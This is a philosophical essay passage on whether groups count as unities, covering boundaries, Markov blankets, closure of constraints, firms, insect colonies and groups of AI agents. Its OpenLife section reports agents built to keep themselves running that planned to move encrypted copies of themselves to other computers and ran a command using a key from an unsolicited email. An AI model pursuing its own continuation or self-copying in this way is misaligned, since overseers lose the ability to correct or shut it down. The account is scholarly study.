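Some philosophers object to treating a group as a black box. *Explaining collective agency* argues that explaining what an organised group does requires knowing what the members involved believe and intend. The random dictator case lends this some support, because the country's swings look arbitrary from outside and make sense only to someone who knows whose preferences decided each time. Jørgensen and colleagues could reply that they set out to predict behaviour, and they do not claim that rational, goal-driven behaviour is all there is to agency.

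A defender of organisational closure would require more than the members' states of mind. Fourie lists three conditions that enactive philosophers commonly set for agency. An agent must mark itself off from its surroundings instead of relying on an observer to do it. Its standards of success must come from what it needs to keep existing. And it must actively regulate its dealings with its environment. Fourie reports that Barandiaran and Almendros applied these conditions in 2025 and concluded that current large language models are not agents. Dai, however, thinks such a model could reasonably count as one under List and Pettit's definition.

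The simulated countries would fail too. The researchers decided which citizens belonged to which country, and the populations stayed fixed. Each country adjusted its pollution to what the others emitted, but none did anything to keep itself in existence. A country that polluted too much got a lower payoff but was in no danger of ceasing to exist.

A group that jointly pursues a harmful goal is dangerous even if it lasts for a single decision and does nothing to preserve itself, so someone who fears what a group might do has little reason to care whether it sustains itself. Some groups meet only one of these two standards. A conversation between two friends may sustain itself without pursuing any goal. The actor and critic in a reinforcement learning system can pursue reward without doing anything to keep each other in existence.

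A group's boundary is harder to set aside on the behavioural view, because an investigator has to say which parts make up the group before she can test it. She could try many groupings and keep the one that predicts best, thereby discovering the boundary rather than choosing it. But several groupings may pass at once. A ministry, the government it belongs to and an alliance of governments might each respond to events as a single agent would. All three would then count as agents, and the test would give no reason to regard any one of them as the real unity.

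## Whether a unity needs a boundary of its own making

A ministry, the government it belongs to and an alliance of governments may each behave like a single agent. One way to decide which one counts as the unity is to ask which draws its own boundary. Varela relied on boundaries when he argued that societies are not autopoietic, but he had two separate requirements for a boundary. It had to enclose a region of space, and the system itself had to produce it.

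A thing can meet either requirement without the other. Tomato plants in a greenhouse are enclosed, but they did not build the greenhouse. The members of a chess club decide who belongs, but nothing encloses them, since they live all over town.

A cell needs its membrane to stop its molecules from dispersing, but a club can keep its members without enclosing them. A chess player can spend a month in Lisbon and return to the same club because she remembers when it meets and the other members remember her. Appointments and memory hold the club together much as a membrane holds a cell together, so the biological reason for requiring an enclosure does not apply to clubs.

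The requirement that a system draw its own boundary is harder to give up, and Varela kept it in his definition of autonomy. Without it, the people in a town whose surnames begin with K would count as a unity once somebody listed them.

Autopoiesis is continual renewal, so whether a boundary is of a unity's "own making" depends on who maintains it now, not on who invented it. A club's boundary can qualify even if the people who wrote the club's rules died a century ago.

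### Four kinds of boundary

| Boundary | What draws it | What it keeps out | What would end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cell's membrane | The cell's own chemistry | Most outside molecules | The cell stops replacing its lipids |
| A club's membership rule | Members, when they admit, refuse and expel people | Non-members, from matches and votes | Members stop applying the rule |
| A register of companies | A public registrar, from documents that companies file | A company's creditors, from its shareholders' own property | The registrar strikes the company off |
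| A statistical boundary | Either the system or the scientist who models it, depending on whom one asks | Any influence that bypasses the boundary | A new channel opens between inside and outside |

Club members sometimes need outsiders to enforce their rule, as when they call the police to remove a gatecrasher who refuses to leave. The members still set the boundary, because the police remove him on the grounds that the members have said he does not belong. The rule also passes McMullin's test of keeping two similar networks apart. Two chess clubs can share a hall on the same evening and remain separate, because each has its own fixtures and its own list of who may play in them.

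A company has at least two boundaries, one in law and one in its daily work, and either can exist without the other. Suppose a registrar strikes off a bakery because its owner forgot to file the accounts. The company no longer exists in law, but the bakers arrive the next morning, the manager sends home a man who is not on the rota, and only the usual people may order flour on the bakery's account. Conversely, a shell company may stay on the register for years with no staff and no business.

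The register therefore does not set the boundary of the working firm. It can still affect whether the firm survives, since a bank may freeze the account of a company that has been struck off. But a cell's surroundings can also kill it without making its membrane. If the bakery is a unity, it is one because of how its own people hand out keys, shifts and authority to spend.

### A statistical boundary worked by hand

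The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the Markov blanket in 1988 as a tool for reasoning with probabilities. It is a set of variables that screens some variables off from the rest. Parr, Da Costa and Friston (2020), in *Markov blankets, information geometry and stochastic thermodynamics*, use it to define the boundary of a system. With m for the states inside, e for those outside and b for those of the boundary, the condition is:

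p(m, e | b) = p(m | b) p(e | b)

In words, once someone knows the state of the boundary, learning about the outside tells her nothing more about the inside.

Suppose a chess club hears from its league only through notices its secretary posts. The league moves a match in 20 per cent of weeks. The secretary posts a notice 90 per cent of the time when the match has moved, and by mistake 10 per cent of the time when it has not. The team comes on the new day 80 per cent of the time if there is a notice and 10 per cent of the time if there is none.

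Without knowing about the notice, an observer can learn a good deal about the team from the league. The team comes on the new day with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73 if the match has moved, and 0.17 if it has not. Now suppose she sees a notice:

- A notice goes up in 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26 of weeks.
- Given a notice, the match has really moved with probability 0.18 / 0.26, or about 0.69.
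- Given a notice, the team comes on the new day with probability 0.8.
- Given a notice, both things happen with probability (0.2 × 0.9 × 0.8) / 0.26, or about 0.55.

The condition holds, since 0.69 × 0.8 is also about 0.55. It holds in weeks without a notice too, so the notice is a Markov blanket between team and league.

A single leak of information can break the blanket. Suppose a player's brother works for the league, and after a notice the team now comes with probability 0.95 if the match has moved and 0.5 if the secretary has made a mistake. Given a notice, the probability that the match has moved and the team comes is then 0.66, while multiplying the separate probabilities gives 0.56. The two events are no longer independent given the notice, so the notice alone is not a blanket, though the notice and the brother's messages together may be.

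In a larger network, the blanket of a variable consists of its direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a burglar alarm. A burglar or a cat can cause movement, and either movement or a power surge can set off the alarm. The blanket of "movement" contains the burglar, the cat, the alarm and the surge. The surge is included because, once the alarm has rung, learning that there was a surge makes movement less likely.

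### Friston's use of blankets for living things and groups

In *Life as we know it*, the neuroscientist Karl Friston (2013) used this tool to build a theory of living things. He divided the blanket into sensory states, which the outside affects, and active states, through which the inside affects the outside. In a cell, the membrane supplies the sensory states and the protein filaments beneath it the active ones. Friston argued that any system with a blanket will appear to preserve itself, provided its long-run averages settle down. Its inside will seem to infer what lies beyond the blanket and to act to keep the whole system within its usual range.

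Friston supported the argument with a simulated "primordial soup" of particles that affect one another only at short range. He took the eight most densely connected particles as the inside and used the rule for causes and effects to find their blanket. The blanket particles surrounded the eight, much as a membrane would. Friston called this kind of self-preservation a simple form of autopoiesis, but the particles only move and change state. They don't make new particles, whereas the catalyst in the 1974 model makes links. The simulation therefore shows at most a boundary forming without any production of components.

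Friston's followers have extended the idea to groups, in which the members' own blankets could form a larger one. *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (2026) sets out conditions under which several artificial agents would have a collective blanket. Roughly, the states through which some agents interact with the group's surroundings must screen the rest of the group from those surroundings. Human groups seldom have such clear boundaries. According to *An active inference model of collective intelligence* (2021), the statistical boundaries of interacting people are often "transient, distributed, and multiple". In a firm, for example, outsiders can influence any of the staff directly, through their telephones and families.

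Waade, Olesen and colleagues (2025), in *As One and Many*, simulated a group that has a Markov blanket. The group played a slot machine with three arms, one of which gave the preferred result 80 per cent of the time and the others 20 per cent. One agent passed the results to between 4 and 100 agents, which voted on which arm to pull, and another agent pulled each arm with a probability equal to that arm's share of the votes. When the voters were identical, the group chose as consistently as each of them did. When their preferred results differed, the group behaved much more randomly. Waade and colleagues arranged the agents by hand and left aside how a group might come to have such an arrangement, so their results do not bear on whether a group can make its own boundary.

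### Whether the blanket belongs to the system or to the model

Bruineberg and colleagues object that Friston's theory treats a feature of a model as a feature of the world. In their view, Pearl's Markov blankets belong to a statistical model, much as contour lines belong to a map, but Friston needs them to be real boundaries in the world. Pearl's mathematics does not show that such boundaries exist.

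They give an example in which the rule puts the boundary in the wrong place. When a doctor taps a patient's knee, the hammer and the patient's own motor command can each make the same spinal neurons fire. Because the hammer and the command share this effect, the hammer falls within the command's blanket. Similarly, if either a manager's instruction or a court order can cause a firm to pay a refund, the court order is part of the instruction's blanket, though few people would regard the court as part of the firm's boundary.

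Their more general objection is that a blanket depends on the chosen model. Scientists usually prefer the simplest model that predicts well. If the player's brother seldom passes anything on, a model without him may predict the team's behaviour almost as well, and a scientist may reasonably choose it. The notice is a blanket in that model but not in a more detailed one that includes him. People who build such models often acknowledge this dependence. *Environment-Centric Active Inference* (2024) states that the researcher has to design the blanket and that the right choice depends on the goal. Ramstead, Kirchhoff and colleagues, by contrast, described themselves in *Multiscale integration* (2019) as "letting the biological systems carve out their own boundaries".

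Marco Facchin, in a commentary published with Bruineberg and colleagues' paper, added that using the procedure to find systems is circular. A scientist must decide which variables lie inside a system before tracing its blanket. For example, Friston chose eight particles, and a different number would have given a different blanket.

Friston replied that no blanket is privileged, but that blankets are still not arbitrary. He held that a system may have several real divisions, at one scale or many, and concluded that it is "Markov blankets all the way down – and all the way up". Ramstead replied in *The empire strikes back* (2021) that Pearl's blankets and Friston's are the same construct in different mathematical settings, and that one can use the construct without claiming that blankets exist in nature. Seth, Korbak and Tschantz took a middle position in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations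 under the Free Energy Principle* (2022), arguing that a blanket may usefully approximate a real boundary without being one.

In their rejoinder, *The Emperor Is Naked* (2022), Bruineberg and colleagues argued that the two constructs differ because Friston's version adds assumptions about which parts of a system may influence which. Biehl, Pollock and Kanai had already found, in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* (2020), that Friston and his colleagues used two blanket conditions, neither of which implies the other. Bruineberg and colleagues also asked for a stable, non-arbitrary way to match a model to the thing it describes.

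Friston is right that having several boundaries does not make them unreal. A ministry and its government may both have real boundaries. But the reason for looking at boundaries was to identify the unity, and if a system has Markov blankets at every scale, finding one does not show whether the ministry or the government is the unity.

The idea of a Markov blanket has also become looser over time. In 2013 Friston denied that a candle flame could have a blanket, because the flow of gas destroys any pattern of molecular interactions almost at once. Ramstead (2022), in *One person's modus ponens*, reported that essentially all systems with enough dimensions have blankets if the blankets may leak a little, and he suggested that this might include candle flames. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) offers a method for tracking moving boundaries, and flames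 are among its intended cases. This makes blankets more useful for describing things, but having one does not distinguish a firm, because nearly every large system has one.

The formula also doesn't specify who maintains the boundary. If the league appointed the secretary and forbade all other contact with the players, every probability in the worked example could stay the same and the notice would still be a blanket, but the league would be imposing it. Even if Friston's critics are wrong and blankets are features of the world, a blanket alone does not show that a group draws its own boundary.

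### Whether "space" can be abstract

Varela and colleagues allowed that an autopoietic system could exist in a non-physical space, provided the entities in that space have the right properties. If messages or duties have those properties, an institution might have a boundary in the space they make up.

In *Autopoiesis, Autonomy, and Organizational Biology*, Bich and Arnellos (2012) argue for a stricter condition, that autopoiesis can occur only in domains whose components are transformed as molecules are, not in systems whose components stay fixed and only change state. A person who joins a chess club changes from non-member to member, but the club does not produce her. Luhmann's communications fit the condition better, because they last only briefly and new ones must replace them. On this reading, whether an institution has the right kind of boundary depends on whether it produces the right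 kind of component, so Varela's boundary argument is not sufficient on its own.

The word "topological" also implies a space in which some points count as near others, so that there are paths from one region to another. A membership list sorts people into members and non-members, with nothing between the two groups. A closed convent comes closer to having an enclosure in a space of messages, if every letter and visitor has to go through the doorkeeper. Few firms or clubs come this close, because most of their members deal with outsiders every day.

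Leydesdorff, in *The ‘Post-Institutional’ Perspective*, regards a social system's boundary as an expectation that people can question and revise, and doubts that it is a thing. A system could still make such a boundary itself, provided the people who hold the expectation are participants who act on it. A chess player who refuses to record a stranger's result in the club championship meets this condition, while a sociologist who merely expects the club to end somewhere does not.

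### What each answer costs

If a system must be enclosed by a physical boundary of its own making to count as autopoietic, then no ordinary institution qualifies, and neither does an ant colony whose workers forage far from the nest. This requirement is consistent and keeps "autopoietic" close to its meaning for cells. But it excludes a chess club along with the set of townspeople whose surnames begin with K, so another term is needed for what the club has and the set lacks. Varela meant "autonomy" to be that term.

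If any line between insiders and outsiders is enough to make a group a unity, then a supermarket's loyalty scheme is one. It has a list of members and gives discounts only to them, though most of them have never dealt with one another. The supermarket's computer keeps the list, and the members cannot change it.

A better criterion drops the enclosure but still requires the participants' own dealings to maintain the boundary. This includes the chess club and the working bakery and excludes the loyalty scheme and the shell company. Meeting the criterion does not show that the club is autopoietic, because the definition of autopoiesis also requires production. Some cases are also a matter of degree, such as a subsidiary whose parent company approves every appointment but whose staff decide whom to trust with the work.

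The boundary of a group of AI agents is usually imposed on it. An operator decides which accounts the agents have, which files they may open and which parts of a network they can reach. These limits can form a much cleaner Markov blanket than any firm's, but the agents did not set them and may be unable to change them. The agents might still draw a narrower boundary within those limits, for example by sharing work only with agents that have kept earlier agreements.

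### How to tell whether a group maintains its own boundary

To find out who maintains a boundary, an investigator would have to disturb it, because an unchallenged boundary looks the same whoever maintains it. She could destroy a chess club's membership list and send in a stranger who claims to belong. If the members question him, rebuild the list from memory and go on refusing outsiders, they are maintaining the boundary. The owner of the hall where they meet is maintaining it if they wait for him to issue a new list. Entomologists run a similar test when they put an ant from another nest among a colony's workers.

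To test whether a group of AI agents maintains its own boundary, an investigator would first have to remove the limits set by the operator. She could give an outside agent the same accounts and permissions as the members and see whether they still treat it differently. She would also need to check their instructions, since a prompt to ignore strangers is another limit set by the operator. Agents might also exclude a newcomer because each of them individually avoids unfamiliar names. To rule that out, she could put the same agents together with no history of joint work. Suppose they treat the newcomer like anyone else at first, exclude it once they have begun working together, and exclude it again after she erases their record of who belongs. In that case, their joint activity probably maintains the boundary.

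## Whether a collective must produce its own members

Varela held that the relations in a firm are not relations of production. His argument still applies to a group that maintains its own boundary, because a chess club, for example, can keep strangers out without having made any of its members. Looking at how an institution gets its staff is a good way to check his claim.

### Making, recruiting, training and appointing

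A hospital that needs a night nurse for Ward 6 recruits someone who already exists, whereas making her would mean bringing a new person into existence. Training her changes what she can do, and appointing her changes what other people expect of her and allow her to do.

Institutions mostly recruit, train and appoint their members instead of producing them. A bakery, for example, hires a baker who learned the trade elsewhere, spends two weeks teaching him to use its ovens and then assigns him to a shift. Even in a hospital's maternity ward, the mothers' bodies produce the babies, and the babies do not become hospital staff.

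Of these activities, training has the best claim to be production. Maturana and Varela counted transformation as production, so a cell that alters an imported molecule has produced a component. A teaching hospital that turns a school-leaver into a nurse seems to do something similar. But a cell uses up the amino acids that it joins into a protein, whereas the student is still the same person when she qualifies and can take her skills to another hospital. The hospital produced her nursing skills, but it did not produce her or much else that the ward needs from her, such as her eyesight, her hands and her command of language.

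A defender of social autopoiesis can reply that the components are roles, not people. The hospital created the post of night nurse on Ward 6, for example. Roles can also produce further roles, since the matron's post carries the authority to create nursing posts. On this view, people enter the hospital as raw material, and the hospital turns them into role-holders.

The hospital does make its roles, even in the strict sense. But the components of an autopoietic system must also regenerate the network by interacting, and a vacant post does not interact. The matron creates the new post, using the authority of her own role. If the component is instead the occupied role, meaning the nurse on duty, the hospital produces the role but not the person, and the work depends on the person.

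### Whether firms pass the six-point test

In *Social Autopoiesis?*, Urrestarazu (2014) applied the six-point test of 1974 to social systems. He argued that an investigator has to look inside a system's boundary and observe how the components produce one another, where they are and when they interact, because self-organisation, a boundary and some autonomous behaviour are not enough to pass the test.

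His answer depends on what the components are. If they are physical agents interacting in physical space, a social organisation is not autopoietic. If they are processes in which people take part as actors, some social systems might be autopoietic in an abstract space, but one would have to check each case against the rules. In a bakery, such processes might include ordering flour and closing the accounts, and the same person could take part in both.

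Urrestarazu also proposed that systems can behave more or less autonomously, and that the degree a system can reach depends on how autonomous its components are. Laws, customs and coercion make people act on rules that are not their own. He concluded that a human organisation could reach the autonomy of an autopoietic system only by restricting its members more than spontaneous human behaviour allows. This may well limit how tightly anyone can integrate a firm, but controlling members closely, as a labour camp does, is different from producing them.

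Two commentaries on the article objected to his approach. *Autopoiesis and Autonomy in the Space of Meaning* (2014) holds that social systems operate in a space of meaning, where the classic rules are misleading, but it credits him with separating autopoiesis from autonomy.

 

*Against a Reductive Materialism of the Social* (2014) accuses him of reducing the social to material reality and recommends Luhmann instead. The charge is harsh, since he allowed processes in an abstract space as components. Anyone who sets the rules aside and still calls a firm autopoietic needs some other test that the firm could fail.

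Radosavljevic (2008), in *Autopoiesis vs. social autopoiesis*, applied the same test to firms and concluded that they can pass it. On this account, a firm exists in a "communicative space", and its components are the parts of its employees' communication that are specific to the firm. For a baker, these would include how he reports a faulty oven but not how he talks to his children. A firm plausibly produces these parts, since nobody has them before joining. But the test does not specify what to count as components, so it cannot be used to choose between this conclusion and Urrestarazu's about physical agents.

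Other writers start by assuming that firms are autopoietic. In *The senses and memory of a firm*, Maula (2000) treats the firm as autopoietic to identify how it senses its surroundings and how it remembers. This approach may help a manager, but it is not evidence that the firm produces its own components.

### Why it matters that components decay

Bich and Arnellos explain that production is so central to the biological case partly because a cell's molecules break down even when nothing disturbs the cell. The parts of a self-repairing robot, by contrast, can stay as they are until something damages them. Production in a cell also goes beyond repair and replacement. The cell uses the product of one reaction to make other molecules, and it breaks some molecules down to release energy.

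They also distinguish two kinds of circle. In the first, the results of a system's actions stay within the system. In the second, an investigator can also trace the production of each component to processes inside the system. A bakery has something like the first, since sales pay for the flour for the next day's bread, but not the second. Cells also import some ready-made parts, such as potassium, but in a bakery ready-made parts carry out most of the operations.

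Institutions have some of the instability that Bich and Arnellos require. Staff retire, skills fade, and a post lapses if nobody remembers what it was for. Bich and Arnellos quote Di Paolo's notion of precarious processes, which would run down if they were cut off from the network they sustain. The role of night nurse on Ward 6 is precarious in this way because it ends when the hospital closes, but the nurse is not, since she can look for another job.

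### Closure of constraints

Montévil and Mossio (2015) later refined the account of what has to be produced. In *Biological organisation as closure of constraints*, they object that the theory of autopoiesis never specified which constituents of a cell form the closed circle. Drawing on Mossio's work with the philosopher Alvaro Moreno, they propose that the circle consists of constraints, which channel processes without being used up by them.

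More exactly, C is a constraint on a process that turns A into B, over a timescale τ, if two conditions hold:

1. The process goes differently when C acts on it.
2. The aspects of C that make this difference are unchanged by the process over τ.

Blood vessels, for example, carry oxygen close to every cell. Their shape stays the same while the blood circulates, but changes over months or years. An enzyme likewise speeds up a reaction and is unchanged by it, but eventually decays.

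Since constraints wear out, something has to renew them. One constraint depends on another if the second channels a process that produces or repairs the relevant aspects of the first. A set of constraints is closed if each member depends directly on another member and helps to produce or maintain another. Closure is strict if the set also cannot be split into two closed sets.

An invented hospital can illustrate this with three constraints:

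| Constraint | What it channels | Time that takes | What renews it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty rota | Nurses' movements to wards and classrooms | 1 day | Planning, guided by the skills register |
| Skills register | The planning of the next rota | 7 days | Assessments, set by the training course |
| Training course | Newcomers' progress to qualification | 90 days | Revision by senior nurses on days the rota sets aside |

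A day's work does not change the rota, planning does not change the register, and teaching a class of newcomers does not change the course. Each constraint depends on one of the others and supports another, and no smaller set of them is closed. If the hospital handed its training to an outside college, the set would no longer be closed, because the rota would no longer help to maintain anything the register depends on.

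Montévil and Mossio hold that a closed set must combine different timescales, and the example shows why. Subtract from each constraint's timescale the timescale of the constraint that renews it:

- Rota: 1 − 7 = −6
- Register: 7 − 90 = −83
- Course: 90 − 1 = 89

The differences add up to zero, as in any single loop, because each number is added once and subtracted once. So unless all the timescales are equal, at least one constraint depends on a slower one and at least one depends on a faster one. Here the course depends on a faster constraint, the rota, and lasts only if the rota keeps releasing senior nurses month after month.

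The hospital in this example does not produce its nurses. They pass through its constraints, much as blood passes through vessels. If closure of constraints is the right standard, a collective does not have to produce its own members, as long as it renews the structures that channel what they do.

Mossio himself is more sceptical about institutions. In *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, Mossio and Bich (2017) allow that symbioses and ecosystems might achieve closure, but call closure "highly unlikely" beyond the biological realm. Montévil and Mossio discuss a human group in which some members hunt and others cook. They suggest that the group lacks strict closure because its members depend on hunting only indirectly, through further processes such as cooking. Each person is also already a closed system, so the group splits into smaller closed sets.

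That reasoning does not exclude the hospital's rota, register and course, which depend on one another directly and are not closed separately. A stronger objection is that a rota has no effect unless nurses read and follow it. But Montévil and Mossio count messenger RNA, the molecule that carries the instructions for a protein, as a constraint, even though it has no effect without ribosomes to read it. The hospital does not make its nurses as the cell makes its ribosomes, but this difference alone does not disqualify it, since the definition allows a closed set to rely on outside constraints. The difference may instead suggest that the definition is too easy to meet.

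### Garson's objection and the replies

In *Against Organizational Functions*, the philosopher Justin Garson (2017) makes a similar objection to theories that explain biological functions by self-maintenance. He borrows an example from Christopher Boorse, in which a laboratory hose springs a leak and the escaping gas knocks out any scientist who tries to seal it. The leak persists because it knocks out scientists, yet nobody would say that this is its function.

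Closure of constraints can exclude this case. The gas prevents repair, but no constraint in the laboratory channels a process that makes or renews the hole. According to Montévil and Mossio, the water cycle also lacks closure, because clouds, rain and rivers turn into one another but do not constrain one another. The ground and the sun do shape the cycle, but they lie outside it. Garson accepts that requiring different parts to contribute in different ways can probably exclude candle flames as well. A defender of closure can use this further requirement to answer the candle example that Villalobos and Ward used against the enactivists.

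Garson's harder case is panic disorder. Someone feels light-headed in a yoga posture, mistakes the feeling for a heart attack and panics. Afterwards she watches her body more anxiously, so she notices more such feelings. She also avoids the posture, so she never learns that it is harmless. Her vigilance, her false belief and her attacks help sustain the disorder in different ways, but it seems wrong to say that panic attacks have the function of making her vigilant.

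*Closure of Constraints as a Theoretical Model* (Rider 2024) collects several replies. One is that closure requires more than a cycle. Balls on a frictionless billiard table could keep striking one another for ever, but their collisions would not produce or maintain the balls. Another is that only the largest set of mutually dependent constraints in the available description counts as closed. A panic disorder, for example, belongs to a person whose nervous system detects danger where there is none, so it does not achieve closure independently.

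Garson had already objected to a version of this second reply that ties functions to the survival of the organism. He argued that it abandons the theory's generality, since the theory's defenders also want to attribute functions to parts of ecosystems. The rule about the largest set avoids this objection because it does not mention organisms, but it creates a problem for institutions. If a hospital and its city maintain each other directly, the hospital is only part of a larger closed system. The same may be true of the city and its country. Montévil and Mossio recognised this problem for organisms that depend on one another and proposed a "tendency to closure", which Rider describes as a matter of degree. A hospital could then be a unity to some extent, even within a larger one.

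Rider's own defence is that closure should be treated as a general model rather than a definition of life. The biologist Richard Levins argued in 1966 that a model can't maximise generality, realism and precision at once. A very general model will fit some odd cases, and scientists should judge it by how well it guides research. Researchers have used closure, for instance, to model how breast tissue forms as cells rearrange the fibres around them. This defence is reasonable in biology, but it makes closure less useful for deciding what an institution is, because a hospital could fit the model without being a unity, just as a panic disorder can fit it without being an organism.

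Garson objected to the ideas only as a theory of function, and he granted that they might work as a theory of biological autonomy or individuality.

### How AI agents differ from employees

A baker exists before a bakery hires him and still exists after he leaves. An AI agent may exist only as a member of its group. For example, if an agent writing a program starts a second agent to test the program, the second agent is created as a member of the group rather than recruited from outside, and it may end with its task.

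Even so, the first agent does not carry out most of the work of making the second. It sends a request, and a computer then runs the model using its weights, the numbers fixed in training that determine how it responds. Someone who orders a meal in a restaurant also causes it to exist, but the cook makes it. How much a group of agents produces therefore depends on which activity one considers:

| What an agent does | Whether this is production in the strict sense |
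|---|---|
| Starts another agent | Partly. A new running instance comes into existence, but weights and hardware from outside do most of the making |
| Writes the new agent's instructions | Yes, of the text, which becomes part of the new agent |
| Instructs an agent that is already running | Yes, of a message, but not of the agent that receives it |
| Edits the shared memory | Yes, if the memory is a component of the group |
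| Runs on weights, chips and electricity | No, because the group uses these without making them |

A group could thus produce nearly all of its components if they were texts, but if they are running agents, it produces them only in part. Weights also differ from the potassium a cell imports, because they determine how an agent interprets every instruction. In Montévil and Mossio's terms they are a constraint, since running an agent does not use them up. Ordinarily, nothing in the group renews them. If the agents trained a new model and later members ran on it, the group would produce the most important part of its members, though it would still depend on chips made elsewhere.

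A running agent stops when its session ends, so a lasting group of AI agents has to keep starting new ones. A text file stays as it is until something changes or deletes it. The texts that a group produces most completely are therefore the components that least need continual production. Urrestarazu's limit on integration may not apply to groups of AI agents, because it is based on what spontaneous human behaviour allows.

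### OpenLife

Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026), in *OpenLife*, tried to build agents that act to keep themselves running. They gave six agents access to the internet, to payment systems and to one another, and reported on about twelve weeks of operation up to mid-June 2026. The agents had no assigned task and ran on several models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, which newer models have since surpassed. Each agent paid for its model calls from a budget and would count as dead if the money ran out.

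The underlying model keeps no memory between sessions, so each agent depends on files. Background processes turn its experiences into a network of linked statements, and they revise or prune the links according to meaning. After about ten weeks, the main connected part of one agent's network had 2,690 nodes and 10,210 links. The agent also writes files about how to act and who it takes itself to be. The system loads these files at the start of each session, so what the agent writes in one session shapes the next.

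The first agent originally woke every five minutes and spent most of its daily budget on waking up and going back to sleep. After the researchers lengthened the interval, it named itself sami and rewrote its identity file as a greeting to "the next self who wakes up". This is an example of the loop, because the agent had produced part of its next session. But the researchers had solved the budget problem for it, although they later let the agents set the interval themselves.

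The agents failed to support themselves. They began with a balance of 600 dollars, and the money ran out before any of them earned enough to keep going. From 9 May the researchers provided a basic income of 15 dollars a day. In mid-June a stranger paid 5 dollars for a book of sami's essays, the first income any agent had earned on its own. Masumori and colleagues blame both the agents' limited ability to direct their own work and an internet that offers them few ways to earn money. Sign-up checks, for example, are designed for human users.

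The agents became more active without prompting. The researchers classed a Discord message as spontaneous if nobody had posted in the previous fifteen minutes, and the share of these messages rose until they dominated. But in late April the researchers had removed an instruction not to pursue self-preservation and had begun describing the agents as artificial life. Masumori and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot cleanly separate the effects of these changes from behaviour that arose by itself.

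The group also built some institutions. After one agent ran a command using a key from an unsolicited email, the agents began recording how much they trusted each contact. They set up a system for vouching for one another by signing digital fingerprints of their memories. They also designed a procedure for moving an encrypted copy of an agent to another computer once the group had confirmed that the agent's host computer had failed. Such a copy would come closer to replacing a lost member than hiring does, though it would still need a computer and a model from outside.

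The researchers set up all six agents. People also created accounts, repaired failures and made changes the agents requested, and a seventh agent altered code under human oversight. Masumori and colleagues claim "neither closure nor autopoiesis" for the system. Strictly speaking, the agents produced files, memories and tools, but not the models and machines they ran on.

The outside money does not by itself count against the autonomy of OpenLife's agents, since a cell's sugar comes from outside too. But a cell takes in sugar through channels it builds and maintains, whereas the agents' allowance arrived whatever they did, although they could make it last longer by waking less often. The book sale was different because sami wrote the book, put it on sale and received the money, though the 5 dollars would cover only a third of one day's allowance.

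## Ant and bee colonies as test cases

A honeybee colony comes much closer to making its own members than a hospital, which does not make its nurses, or OpenLife's agents, which did not make the models they ran on. The queen lays the eggs, young workers feed the larvae with jelly from their own glands, and most of the larvae become workers that feed later broods. Workers build the comb from wax they secrete, and guards turn strangers away at the entrance. Varela denied that animal societies have a topological boundary, and he thought that the relations in groups such as firms do not consist of producing components. Both claims are harder to defend for a colony than for a firm.

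### From Wheeler's organism to the superorganism

The American entomologist William Morton Wheeler argued in *The Ant-Colony as an Organism* (1911) that an ant colony is a true organism. He defined an organism as a coordinated system of activities for getting food, producing offspring and protecting itself, and stressed that an organism is a continual process. In his comparison, the queen and the winged males and females are the colony's reproductive cells, the sterile workers and soldiers are the rest of its body, and the nest is its shell.

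Wheeler's best evidence was that colonies repair themselves. If someone removes the workers from a young colony, a queen with enough stored fat will rear another brood. If someone removes the queen, a worker will often begin to lay eggs, but the repair is incomplete because she has not mated and cannot produce more workers. Repair can also fail, as when the larvae of a certain beetle eat much of an ant colony's brood. The ants seem to compensate by trying to turn their remaining queen larvae into workers, but these queen larvae have already developed too far and grow into ants that can do neither job.

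Ecologists of the 1930s extended the idea to whole communities of plants and animals (Huneman 2025, *The Chicago school of ecology's evolutionary superorganism and the clements-wright connection*). According to *Revising the Superorganism* (Canciani, Arnellos and Moreno 2019), the idea declined after the 1960s, when biologists came to prefer explanations based on genes and kinship. David Sloan Wilson and Elliott Sober revived it in 1989, arguing that a colony is a superorganism if natural selection acts more strongly between colonies than within them.

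Some biologists now set a stricter test for superorganisms. *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions* (2023) describes Boomsma's view that a colony becomes a superorganism once its workers' body form irreversibly commits them to being workers. A related definition requires that workers never mate, but *Unexpected worker mating and colony-founding in a superorganism* (2023) reports an exception. These definitions concern how colonies evolved and do not settle whether a colony is autopoietic, because natural selection could favour one colony over another even if neither had a boundary.

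### Recognising nestmates by scent

Ants and bees carry waxy compounds called cuticular hydrocarbons on their bodies, in a blend that differs between colonies. For *Friends and Foes from an Ant Brain's Point of View* (2011), researchers held warm dummies near 60 tethered ants without letting them touch. The dummies carried scent from the ants' own colony, scent from one of two other colonies, or neither, and the observers did not know which dummy was which. Only 1 ant in 20 threatened a dummy with its own colony's scent, while both foreign scents drew significantly more threats.

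Wild honeybees were less consistent. *Increased complexity of worker CHC profiles in Apis dorsata* (2022) describes a similar test in front of the nests of two Asian species. In one species, 77.5 per cent of responses to foreign scent were highly aggressive, compared with 17.5 per cent of responses to the colony's own scent. In the other, the figures were 75 and 37.5 per cent, so the bees quite often attacked a dummy that carried their own colony's scent.

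*The scent of supercolonies* (2009) identified several compounds that differed between hostile populations of Argentine ants. Researchers made these compounds in the laboratory, mixed them with scent from the workers' own colony and put the mixture on living workers. Control ants received the colony scent alone or with a compound that Argentine ants do not carry. The reactions of colony-mates confirmed that ants use such compounds as recognition cues.

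The scent counts as a boundary of the colony's own making only if it comes from the colony. In some ants, members pass the compounds around until they all carry a similar blend, so the blend is a joint product. In honeybees, by contrast, Vernier, Krupp and colleagues (2019) found in *The cuticular hydrocarbon profiles of honey bee workers* that each bee's own body makes her blend, which changes with age and matures only when she becomes a forager. The colony still contributes by providing her surroundings, which also affect the blend.

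In *The Creative Circle*, Varela described how production and boundary depend on each other in a cell. There is a parallel at the entrance to a hive. *Testing learning as alternative to the blank slate hypothesis* (2025) explains that bees from other colonies come to rob honey when food is scarce, and that a few guards bite, drag or sting them. The honey the guards save helps feed the bees that rear the next guards.

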